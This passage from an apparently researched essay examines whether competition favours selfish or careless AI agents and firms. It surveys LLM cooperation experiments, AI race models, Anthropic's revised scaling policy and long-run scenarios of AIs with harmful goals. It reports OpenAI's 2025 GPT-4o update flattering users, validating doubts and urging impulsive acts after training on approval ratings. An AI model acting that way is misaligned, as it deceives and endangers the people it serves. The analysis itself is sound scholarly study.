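Tian's method is closest to self-revision, except that an outside editor rewrote the advice. Only one page of advice existed at a time, so there were no variants to select among. The editor aimed to raise profits across both sellers. Independent competitors would not normally share such an adviser, but two shops might buy pricing software from the same supplier. An adviser working for only one seller might have recommended undercutting the other.

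### Cooperation under selection

People would often want AI agents to cooperate instead of exploiting one another, although cooperation between sellers can harm customers. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether selection would favour cooperation. Twelve agents each started with ten units. In each of twelve rounds, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so generosity could benefit the donor only through reputation. Donors could see how generous their partner had been in the previous round. After the twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

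A gift makes the donor poorer relative to everyone else, so misers should win unless other agents give them less. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose over the generations in three of five runs. With GPT-4o, it fell in all five, though only slightly in absolute terms. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it several times rose and then collapsed.

Small differences at the start may have decided some of the outcomes. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their units in the three successful Claude runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern suggests that a population can end up cooperative or selfish depending on its earliest members.

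In another version, agents could punish their partner by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the partner's. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and on average they ended up with more units than they did without the option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with fewer.

The agents in this experiment knew that the best-performing half would survive, so it involved deliberate planning as well as selection among variants. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The trends could have come partly from how each model revised the strategies it inherited, and selection may not have been the main cause. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to address this problem.

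Vallinder and Hughes obtained opposite trends from the same survival rule, which counts against any simple claim that competition makes AI systems selfish. The models are long out of date, so their ranking is weak evidence about current products. Each population also ran on a single model, whereas agents from different companies would meet in a real market. Generous agents that do well among their own kind might then lose to stingy agents from another company.

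### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

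Part of the cause was a reward signal that the update added to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this weakened the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). People can rate an answer as soon as they read it, but they may not learn for weeks whether it was good advice. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

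OpenAI did not set out to make the model flatter users, but its choice of which version to release also contributed, because it selected among variants for approval. Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off", but that the company launched it because the A/B results were positive. In a later account quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

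The case resembles the experiments up to this point, but then users complained and OpenAI reversed its decision within days. This was long before competition could have shown whether a flattering model would win more customers. Someone reasoning only from the ratings would have predicted that the update would stay.

However, the fault was unusually easy to notice. A model that flattered people slightly less might have passed the same tests without provoking complaints. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found "substantial levels of negative behaviors" even in updated models. It also reports that the behaviour of one model service reversed completely between two tests, two months apart. Companies can evidently change such traits quickly, for better or worse. The audit concludes that outsiders cannot check these traits reliably unless companies disclose their updates.

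## Whether competition selects for careless or ruthless firms

The companies that build AI systems also compete, and Hendrycks's story of the two business agents holds only if the less scrupulous owner expands at the other's expense. Economists were studying this kind of selection among firms long before anyone applied it to AI. They explained how, and under what conditions, an industry could come to consist of careless firms even if no manager chose to be careless.

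### Survival without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict what firms will do even when managers don't know how to maximise profit. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are on that road, and they may look far-sighted but were just lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the travellers stranded on that road would set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change although nobody had changed course.

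Another of Alchian's examples applies well to AI companies. When wages rise, every employer might truthfully say in a survey that they have not cut their workforce. But firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the industry ends up using fewer workers per machine. Interviews with AI executives likewise cannot rule out an industry-wide decline in safety testing. Even if the head of every laboratory sincerely refused to cut testing, it could still decline across the industry if the laboratories that had always tested least grew fastest.

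However, Alchian stressed that a firm needs only a profit to survive, not the highest possible profit. A laboratory that spends 5% of its revenue on safety testing and still makes money can survive against a rival that spends 1%. It fails if the rival uses the savings to take so many customers that the careful laboratory starts making losses.

He also warned that survival can be due to luck alone. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

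Looking only at the largest firms can make recklessness seem more successful than it is. Suppose an industry has 100 careful firms and 100 reckless ones, all of equal size. The careful firms each grow by 20%, while 90 of the reckless firms go bankrupt and the other ten grow fivefold. The ten largest firms are now all reckless, even though the reckless group has shrunk by half. A new firm would be foolish to imitate them, but if the danger comes mainly from whoever has the most powerful AI, the leaders' recklessness matters even if they got there by luck.

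### What selection among firms requires

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the theory further in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They described firms as running on routines, or settled ways of hiring, pricing, testing and choosing what to research. Routines persist as staff come and go, so they play a role similar to genes. Firms with profitable routines expand, while firms with disappointing profits look for new ones, often by copying other firms.

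An AI laboratory might routinely require a safety team to approve every release. This routine could become less common because the laboratories that follow it shrink, or because they abandon it. In the Price equation, the shrinking belongs to the selection term and the abandonment to the copying term.

Business failures can remove such a routine only if they are common, happen before the technology or the law changes, and are caused by the routine. The number of firms also matters. Suppose a careful firm has a 15% chance of failing in any year, and a careless firm has a 10% chance. If an industry starts with 500 of each, about 98 careful and 174 careless firms will remain after ten years, so 64% of the survivors will be careless. But if it starts with only one of each, the careless firm will fail first more than a third of the time.

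The leading AI laboratories are closer to the second case. There are only a handful of them, and a rich backer or a profitable parent company can fund a laboratory through years of losses, which postpones Alchian's test of survival. A laboratory might also fall behind because it has too few chips or chose the wrong research direction. With so few firms and so many other causes of failure, an extra month of safety testing would rarely decide which laboratories survive.

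A laboratory can lose investors, customers and researchers to a rival within a year or two, even if it doesn't fail. But these losses select against caution only if caution, or the delays it causes, drives those groups away.

Imitation is faster still. Alchian expected it to be common because managers often cannot tell what made a firm successful. They copy whatever successful firms seem to share, such as profit margins or advertising budgets. Learning by trial and error is difficult when conditions keep changing. A laboratory that halves its testing time and then has a good year cannot tell whether the cut helped, because its products, customers and rivals have changed too. Other laboratories might copy the cut even if it contributed nothing to that success.

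Among a few well-funded laboratories, imitation and fear of rivals are therefore likely to spread careless or ruthless behavior more than the failure of careful firms does. Both work through people's decisions, so their effects depend on how people behave when they compete.

### Experiments on competition and moral behaviour

Adam Smith thought markets civilise people, while Karl Marx thought they bring out the worst in them. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design their own experiments to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. They picked 50 of the 95 designs at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed, with 18,123 online participants.

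In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they said was correct. Those in the competition group also received a 70-pence bonus if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers measured how much participants exaggerated their scores. In another design, participants competed for symbolic medals, and the researchers measured how generous they then were to the other members of their group.

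When Huber and colleagues analysed every design in the same way, they found that competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the competition group would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The effect also varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The researchers found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly, although the ratings did not predict the size of the effect across all 45 designs.

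In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could improve a participant's chance of winning. If competition encourages whatever wins, the effect should be larger in these designs. The researchers found no clear difference between these designs and the others, but they had too few of each kind to rule one out.

These results count against the idea that competition generally corrupts people. They are less informative about firms, because the participants were strangers competing online for small prizes, with no careers or investors at stake. The experiments also did not include selection, and nobody lost a job for being honest or won a promotion by cheating. A company that promotes its most successful salespeople could end up with dishonest managers even if competition did not change anyone's behaviour.

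### Lenient emissions tests

Competition has a clearer effect when customers want a firm to break the rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. The law required the facilities to fail cars that polluted too much, but drivers wanted to pass, and a facility that passed a car might keep the driver's repair business for years. The state fixed the price of the test, so facilities could not compete on it.

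Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and the researchers found that differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain this. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. There are therefore enough AI laboratories for competition to affect their conduct, even if there are too few for failures to sort them reliably.

Competition increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Inspectors could pass an older car by secretly testing a cleaner one in its place, but for models from 1996 onwards, New York had begun using the car's onboard computer to detect faults.

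New facilities were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. If leniency had spread mainly because strict facilities went out of business, the older survivors should be more lenient. This fits better with owners bending the rules when they fear for their business, since a new facility has few regular customers. Bennett and colleagues also found that facilities responded less to competition if their customers were less likely to leave.

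Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that likewise linked fierce competition to more cheating on emissions. In both industries, other people breathe the exhaust, while the cheating benefits the customer and is hard for regulators to detect.

Some AI safeguards are in a similar position. If a company stops its model from answering dangerous questions about chemistry, it will also turn away some legitimate chemists, who may then choose a more permissive model. The risk that somebody uses the permissive model to build a weapon falls mostly on people who aren't its customers. But a company that leaves its model prone to medical errors endangers its own customers, who have a reason to leave if they find out. AI companies can also compete on price and performance, so they depend less on leniency than the New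 York facilities did.

### A race in which nobody fails

Fear of rivals can lead firms to cut precautions even if no firm goes out of business. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

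Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. The cut also makes its AI 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters to the team only if it wins, which happens about half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain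 and loss are equal and the probability of disaster is 50%.

With n teams, the safety level at this point is μ/(en), capped at 1. Five teams in the same situation would choose a safety level of 0.2, so the probability of disaster would be 80%. Each team would win only a fifth of the time, so it would have less reason to care how safe its own AI is.

More information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable one wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With e at 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. The average lead is one third, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

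A race does not always lead to carelessness, even in a model designed to study that danger. The high figures depend on extreme enmity. If e is 0.2, meaning a rival's success is only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the formula gives five teams a safety level of 1 and no risk. Two bitter enemies also choose complete safety if μ is 2, because capability then matters more and cutting precautions gains them less.

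The teams in the model also all have the same preferences, so none is more reckless than the others. Each cuts its precautions because of what it expects the others to do, which means the teams are anticipating competition rather than being selected by it. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions only slow a team down. In reality, work that makes a model safer can also make it more reliable and easier to sell, but their model includes no customers to reward this work or regulators to require it.

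### Anthropic's pause commitment

When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it committed to pausing the development and release of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the company's change of policy to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. But it also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed its policy because it expected that a careful company might fall behind if it paused, and it gave no example of one that had. A developer's expectation of a race can also help cause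 one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Futurism). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic itself cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

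Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. The company said its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The company also doubted that it could meet the strictest security requirements alone. A company without rivals would have had the same problems, though it could have taken more time to solve them.

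Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The two researchers still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act, whereas a published report admitting high risks would attract less attention. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. On balance, however, they came to see the update more favourably, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep.

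Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to AI companies' safety promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding.

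It is hard to tell from this decision how much commercial pressure influenced Anthropic. A company that wanted to protect its revenue would have dropped the commitment, but so might a company that believed the world would be safer if it stayed at the frontier. In either case, Anthropic gave up the most demanding promise in the policy before anyone had found out how much it would lose by keeping it. The change did not weaken Anthropic's existing safeguards, which it promised to maintain whatever its rivals did.

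### Matching rivals

Anthropic's policy had made some allowance for rivals from the beginning. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, published in 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

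Anthropic had previously promised strong future safeguards that it might weaken if rivals did not match them, but the February 2026 version promised weaker ones that it would strengthen in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk but has not yet matched them.

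Both conditions will be hard to meet, because a single secretive competitor could prevent either from being met. Suppose Anthropic had five such competitors and an independent 80% chance of being able to verify each one's safeguards. Its chance of being able to verify all five would be only about one in three.

Companies that lower their safeguards in response to one another behave much like the teams in the race model. But companies can also raise their safeguards to match a competitor's. Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a clearly better safeguard, if Anthropic can do so at a similar or lower cost, though it did not promise to delay a model to do this.

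Companies have already copied some precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had them too. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. Some other companies now use similar filters.

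None of these precautions required a company to stop developing new models. Publishing a framework costs little, and a company can run a filter while it continues to train and sell AI, but a pause could cost far more. The record so far suggests that companies will copy one another's inexpensive precautions, but there is little evidence that they will adopt or keep the most expensive ones.

Anthropic has also moved towards more outside scrutiny, which a company interested only in cutting corners would have little reason to allow. Under the February policy, it must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, give external reviewers a version with few or no redactions. The reviewers may publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

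However, the commitment applied only to highly capable models whose public reports Anthropic had significantly redacted. None of its models required such a review in February, although it was already running trials. Anthropic also chooses its own reviewers, much as New York drivers choose who tests their cars, so reviewers who want more work may have a reason to be lenient. Publishing their findings should help, because other experts can then criticise a weak review. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

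### Why safety paid in aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as technologies that became safer under competition, but the two became safer for different reasons. Passengers want safe flights, so airlines compete on their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. Better engineering and national and international regulation have also helped. An airline that neglects safety can lose customers, lose money in court, or go out of business. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the airline had to pay costly legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy.

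This worked because competition gave airline passengers more of what they wanted, and they wanted the rules enforced. Passengers share the risk of a crash, so they want the airline to be strict. Competition also gave customers more of what they wanted in emissions testing, but drivers want a lenient inspector because they suffer very little from their own car's exhaust.

Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would erode safety standards. Instead, nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting accidents and waste. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage has also fallen over the decades.

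Customers probably had little direct influence on nuclear safety, since a household cannot choose which reactor its electricity comes from. Regulation is a better explanation for the industry's safety. Some analysts argue that the rules have become excessive and held back a technology that could have reduced air pollution and climate change. The nuclear industry therefore shows that regulators can maintain safety despite competition, but it does not show that competition produces safety.

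AI regulators may have a harder task. Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in many ways nobody has foreseen. They reply that a technology with many uses will undergo many kinds of tests, and they see no reason for these to favour selfish machines. This does not answer the concern about careless firms, because a company can cause a disaster by releasing an inadequately tested model that is not selfish.

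The threat of lawsuits also becomes less effective as the possible damage grows. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average cost to society is $1 billion, but the company's owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their average loss is $100 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would benefit society, but the owners would save money by going without it.

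## Whether good values can survive long-run competition

Airlines and reactor operators compete under courts and regulators. Several writers ask what would happen if competition ran for thousands or millions of years with no authority above the competitors. They worry less about deceit than about how agents use their resources. Whatever an agent spends on art, leisure or care for the weak can't go toward growth, so agents that spend only on growth should end up owning almost everything.

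### Selection at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), works out this argument for settlers spreading between the stars. In his model, a craft called a seed lands at an unclaimed "oasis", such as a star, and grows a colony, which then launches new seeds towards oases further out. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first.

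At the empty edge of settlement, the number of successful seeds that each successful seed produces is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources a colony has available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. A line of colonies shrinks if G is below 1. If G is above 1, the line can grow in number while keeping its place at the frontier. But then some of its colonies could launch earlier or aim further, accept slightly slower growth in numbers, and pull ahead of everyone else. The frontier is stable only when nobody can do this any more. By then the settlers are moving at the highest speed that keeps G at 1, and they have turned their whole surplus into speed.

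Suppose a frontier colony can produce 1,000 seeds, of which one survives on average. A colony that spends a tenth of its resources on festivals can produce only 900, so it leaves an average of 0.9 successors. After 50 generations, its line has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size, while lines without festivals have stayed the same size. This can happen even if the original settlers all loved festivals. Hanson assumes only that colonies come to differ in their values and are free to act on them, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to work.

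Competition might not last long enough to eliminate good values. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that his settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. Probes sent straight to distant galaxies would need only a few generations. After three, the festival-loving line would still be 73% of its original size.

Property rights could also end the race. In an email discussion of the paper in March 1998, Hanson explained that they would be hard to enforce because the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with the settlers' lead. Wei Dai replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area, who would fall behind if they stopped to police their neighbours, unless somebody compensated them. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of greedy and restrained settlers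 depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

### Minds that cost too much

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds. He imagines people "uploading" themselves by scanning their brains and running them as software. An upload could rent one module to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that kept doing these things themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, enjoying the work but paying more for the result. If networks of unconscious modules turned out to be cheapest, competition would produce a rich and inventive society with no conscious beings in it. In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but work without a break, because friendship, games and music no longer help anyone compete.

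Nobody knows whether whole minds would be less efficient than separate modules. A language module might work well only with the particular reasoning module it developed alongside. In that case, something like a human mind could remain the most efficient unit. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to rely on it.

He also explains why life in rich countries differs from these scenarios. Most couples have fewer children than they could support, and children take many years to grow up, so for two centuries wealth has grown faster than population. Neither limit applies to software, and a population of uploads that doubled every week would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks. No economy could keep up, so unless something restricted copying, average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of running a mind.

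Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Uploaded minds have no need to attract mates, and an auditor could verify their abilities with fewer resources than a display would take. Displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

A group can be outcompeted without dying out. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 2% a year, while the other spends more on living well and grows by 1%. After 1,000 years, the second group is about 21,000 times richer than when it started, but its share of all wealth has fallen from a half to about one part in 19,000. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the first group now holds resources that could have supported good lives. He also doubts that the second group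 could protect its property forever.

However, he does not think the less efficient group must lose a war over resources. Unlike competing plants, these agents can form alliances with members of the other group, and advanced minds might be able to make those alliances permanent. Some of those who cared about living well could then join the winning side in exchange for lasting protection.

### A future that nobody chose

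These scenarios belong to a wider class that Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls evolutionary futures, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The outcome must differ greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition, had they been able to. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied, as well as markets and elections that people set up on purpose. An evolutionary future can be good or bad.

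Assadi's historical example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called adopting agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

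The example shows that competition can override what people want for a very long time, though it rests on one plausible reading of the evidence and a guess about what people would have preferred. It does not show that the result is permanent, since industry later transformed the farming societies. According to Assadi, competition could have a permanent effect in two ways. Technology might stop changing, so that whatever wins keeps its advantage. Or competition might change what people value, so that those who later took control of events would choose according to the changed values.

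Many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today. One of Assadi's examples is the strict regulation of nuclear power. He warns against taking much comfort from such cases, because they depend on two conditions that may not last. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, which leaves room for preferences that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes too quickly for selection to take full effect at any one stage.

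Assadi describes three ways societies could avoid practices that win competitions but that nobody wants. A world government could ban these practices, though it could also become a tyranny. Without one, states could still coordinate strongly enough to give the practices up. Failing that, defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their rivals.

Competitors can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing places, moved one place along each day and policed the system themselves. States have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreement is harder when each side hides its strength or cannot prove that it will keep its word. Reliable lie detectors could help, as could large deposits that a state would forfeit for cheating. But technology can also help cheats. In a 2015 programming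 contest based on an imaginary disarmament treaty, the winner wrote innocent-looking inspection software that would accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

The Andaman Islanders had something like a strong defensive advantage, because farmers could not take their land until ships could reach it. Bostrom does not count on defence, and argues that a country that protected leisure and art within its own borders would lose ground to countries that did not, so selection would resume among countries. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself.

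### A lower bound

Assadi combines the three ways out into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He supplies no figures. If the three probabilities were 70%, 60% and 50%, for example, the bound would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. It would be less than 3% if each were 30%, and 73% if each were 90%. The formula therefore shows how confident a person must be to dismiss an evolutionary future, not how likely that future is. The bound falls below 1% if they are 99% sure of a world government, or about 80% sure at each step that the way out will exist.

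The second and third probabilities are conditional. States that have failed to form a world government may have failed because they distrust one another, which would also make other agreements less likely. An estimate of how likely states are to coordinate in general could therefore be too high here.

The inequality also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three ways out are missing. It might not be, because competition might be too weak to determine the future or might lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. If the chance were only 70%, the bound would fall from 21% to 14.7%. The calculation applies only if humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. A 10% chance that it doesn't would lower the original 21% to 18.9%.

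The true probability could also be higher than the bound, because people might fail to use a way out even if one exists. A world government, for example, could govern badly, or break up after a million years and leave most of the future to competition.

### Growing first and spending later

A defensive advantage might be useful even if it arrives late. Until then, a community could compete as hard as anyone, and once it was safe, it could start living by its own values. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with first making this kind of argument, in 2012. In the example of the two groups, the one that valued living well lost almost all of its share because it spent early. If it had reinvested everything for 1,000 years, it would still have owned half of all wealth and could then have spent it however it liked.

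Shulman compared a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives to one that only wants to expand. Both send out probes that carry enormous amounts of information for navigating and building, so an extra instruction to create good lives at the end of the journey adds almost nothing to the load. Shulman suggested it might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, so after 10 billion light-years they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

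Whether such a small handicap matters depends on how far the civilisations can expand. Suppose the two start ten light-years apart and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. In an infinite universe that wasn't expanding, the faster civilisation would take nearly everything, because the slower one would arrive first only within a sphere about five trillion light-years in radius. But space is expanding, so only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable, and the two civilisations would divide these almost equally. With a handicap of 1%, the slower civilisation's sphere would be only about 500 light-years in radius, a tiny part of our galaxy. Shulman's reply therefore depends on the handicap being extremely small.

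Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea further in his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?*, which distinguishes two hopes. People who want the best for themselves might bargain their way to a good world, or people with altruistic values might gain enough influence to create one. Patience matters most for the second hope, because an altruist who cares as much about people in the distant future as about people today can wait to spend, while someone who wants pleasure now can't.

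In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagined that AI systems with harmful goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He drew on a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, each of the hundred competitors should expect to end up with 1%, so humans would keep 99% in expectation. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy whatever strategy works for the AI systems, so their values do not put them at a disadvantage.

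Christiano also described ways this could fail. For example, people need to stay alive while they compete, and it may be easier to build an AI that pursues an easily measured goal than one that pursues what people really want.

*Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to his 2013 essay, argues that people with good values might fail to make the future go well even if they gained disproportionate influence. It concludes that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

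### Costs that good values cannot avoid

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk given in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked which values would lose out in long-run competition even if the people who held them were patient. He set aside two other problems. The first is that he expects machines to outcompete human workers in the long run. Machines could still do the work on behalf of human values, just as a parent can hire a guard to protect their children without being good at guarding. The second is whether developers can control what goals machines have. He assumed that they could give machines whatever goals they wanted.

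Carlsmith separates cases where everyone loses from cases where only good values lose. An arms race between two states is an example of the first. Both would rather spend the money on something else, so both have a reason to sign a treaty. He thinks Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch blurs this distinction. He is optimistic that better technology will help agents avoid many of these shared losses.

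A treaty is no help against what he calls "locust-like" values, meaning a desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets settlers travel 1% faster to the next one. A civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy, even just to turn it into paperclips, would hate to burn it and would gladly agree with similar rivals not to. A locust would gain nothing from the agreement, because it wants to burn the galaxy. As the calculation of the two spheres shows, a 1% lead could be decisive.

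Other handicaps come from how good values require an agent to act while it competes. An agent that refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying and stealing. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny. An agent that copied it to do good later would first have to cause the harm it cares about, and spending resources on good causes afterward would not undo that harm. Good agents may have vulnerable humans to protect, and they may stop to consider whether they are doing the right thing while less thoughtful rivals press ahead. They may also spend resources to ensure their successors share their values, which a rival that doesn't care about its successors' values can avoid.

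Even a small handicap of this kind adds up. Suppose two groups again start with equal wealth, but one grows at 1.9% a year instead of 2% because it checks its successors. After 1,000 years, its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 27%. After 10,000 years it would be close to zero, but growth cannot continue that long. At 2% a year, wealth would multiply by a number with 87 digits, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Limits to growth therefore limit how much a small handicap can reduce a group's share, provided that the competition ends when the growth does.

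When an audience member suggested that such failures might hurt bad values as often as good ones, Carlsmith admitted that his method was slightly unfair, because he could choose, from all possible values, whichever ones would beat the good ones. Real competition might never produce a locust. He also noted that competitiveness is not a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

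Still, competition could make agents more like the locust without making them exactly like it. Agents that come to want resources and power for their own sake may gain an advantage. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to prevent or restrain locust-like values, even though the control this would take frightens him.

### When competition produces values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued for a more hopeful view in a keynote talk that December. He pointed out that human kindness developed through harsh competition, because groups that cooperated could beat individuals who fought alone. If that process produced creatures who value friendship and justice, the theory that competition destroys all such values must be incomplete.

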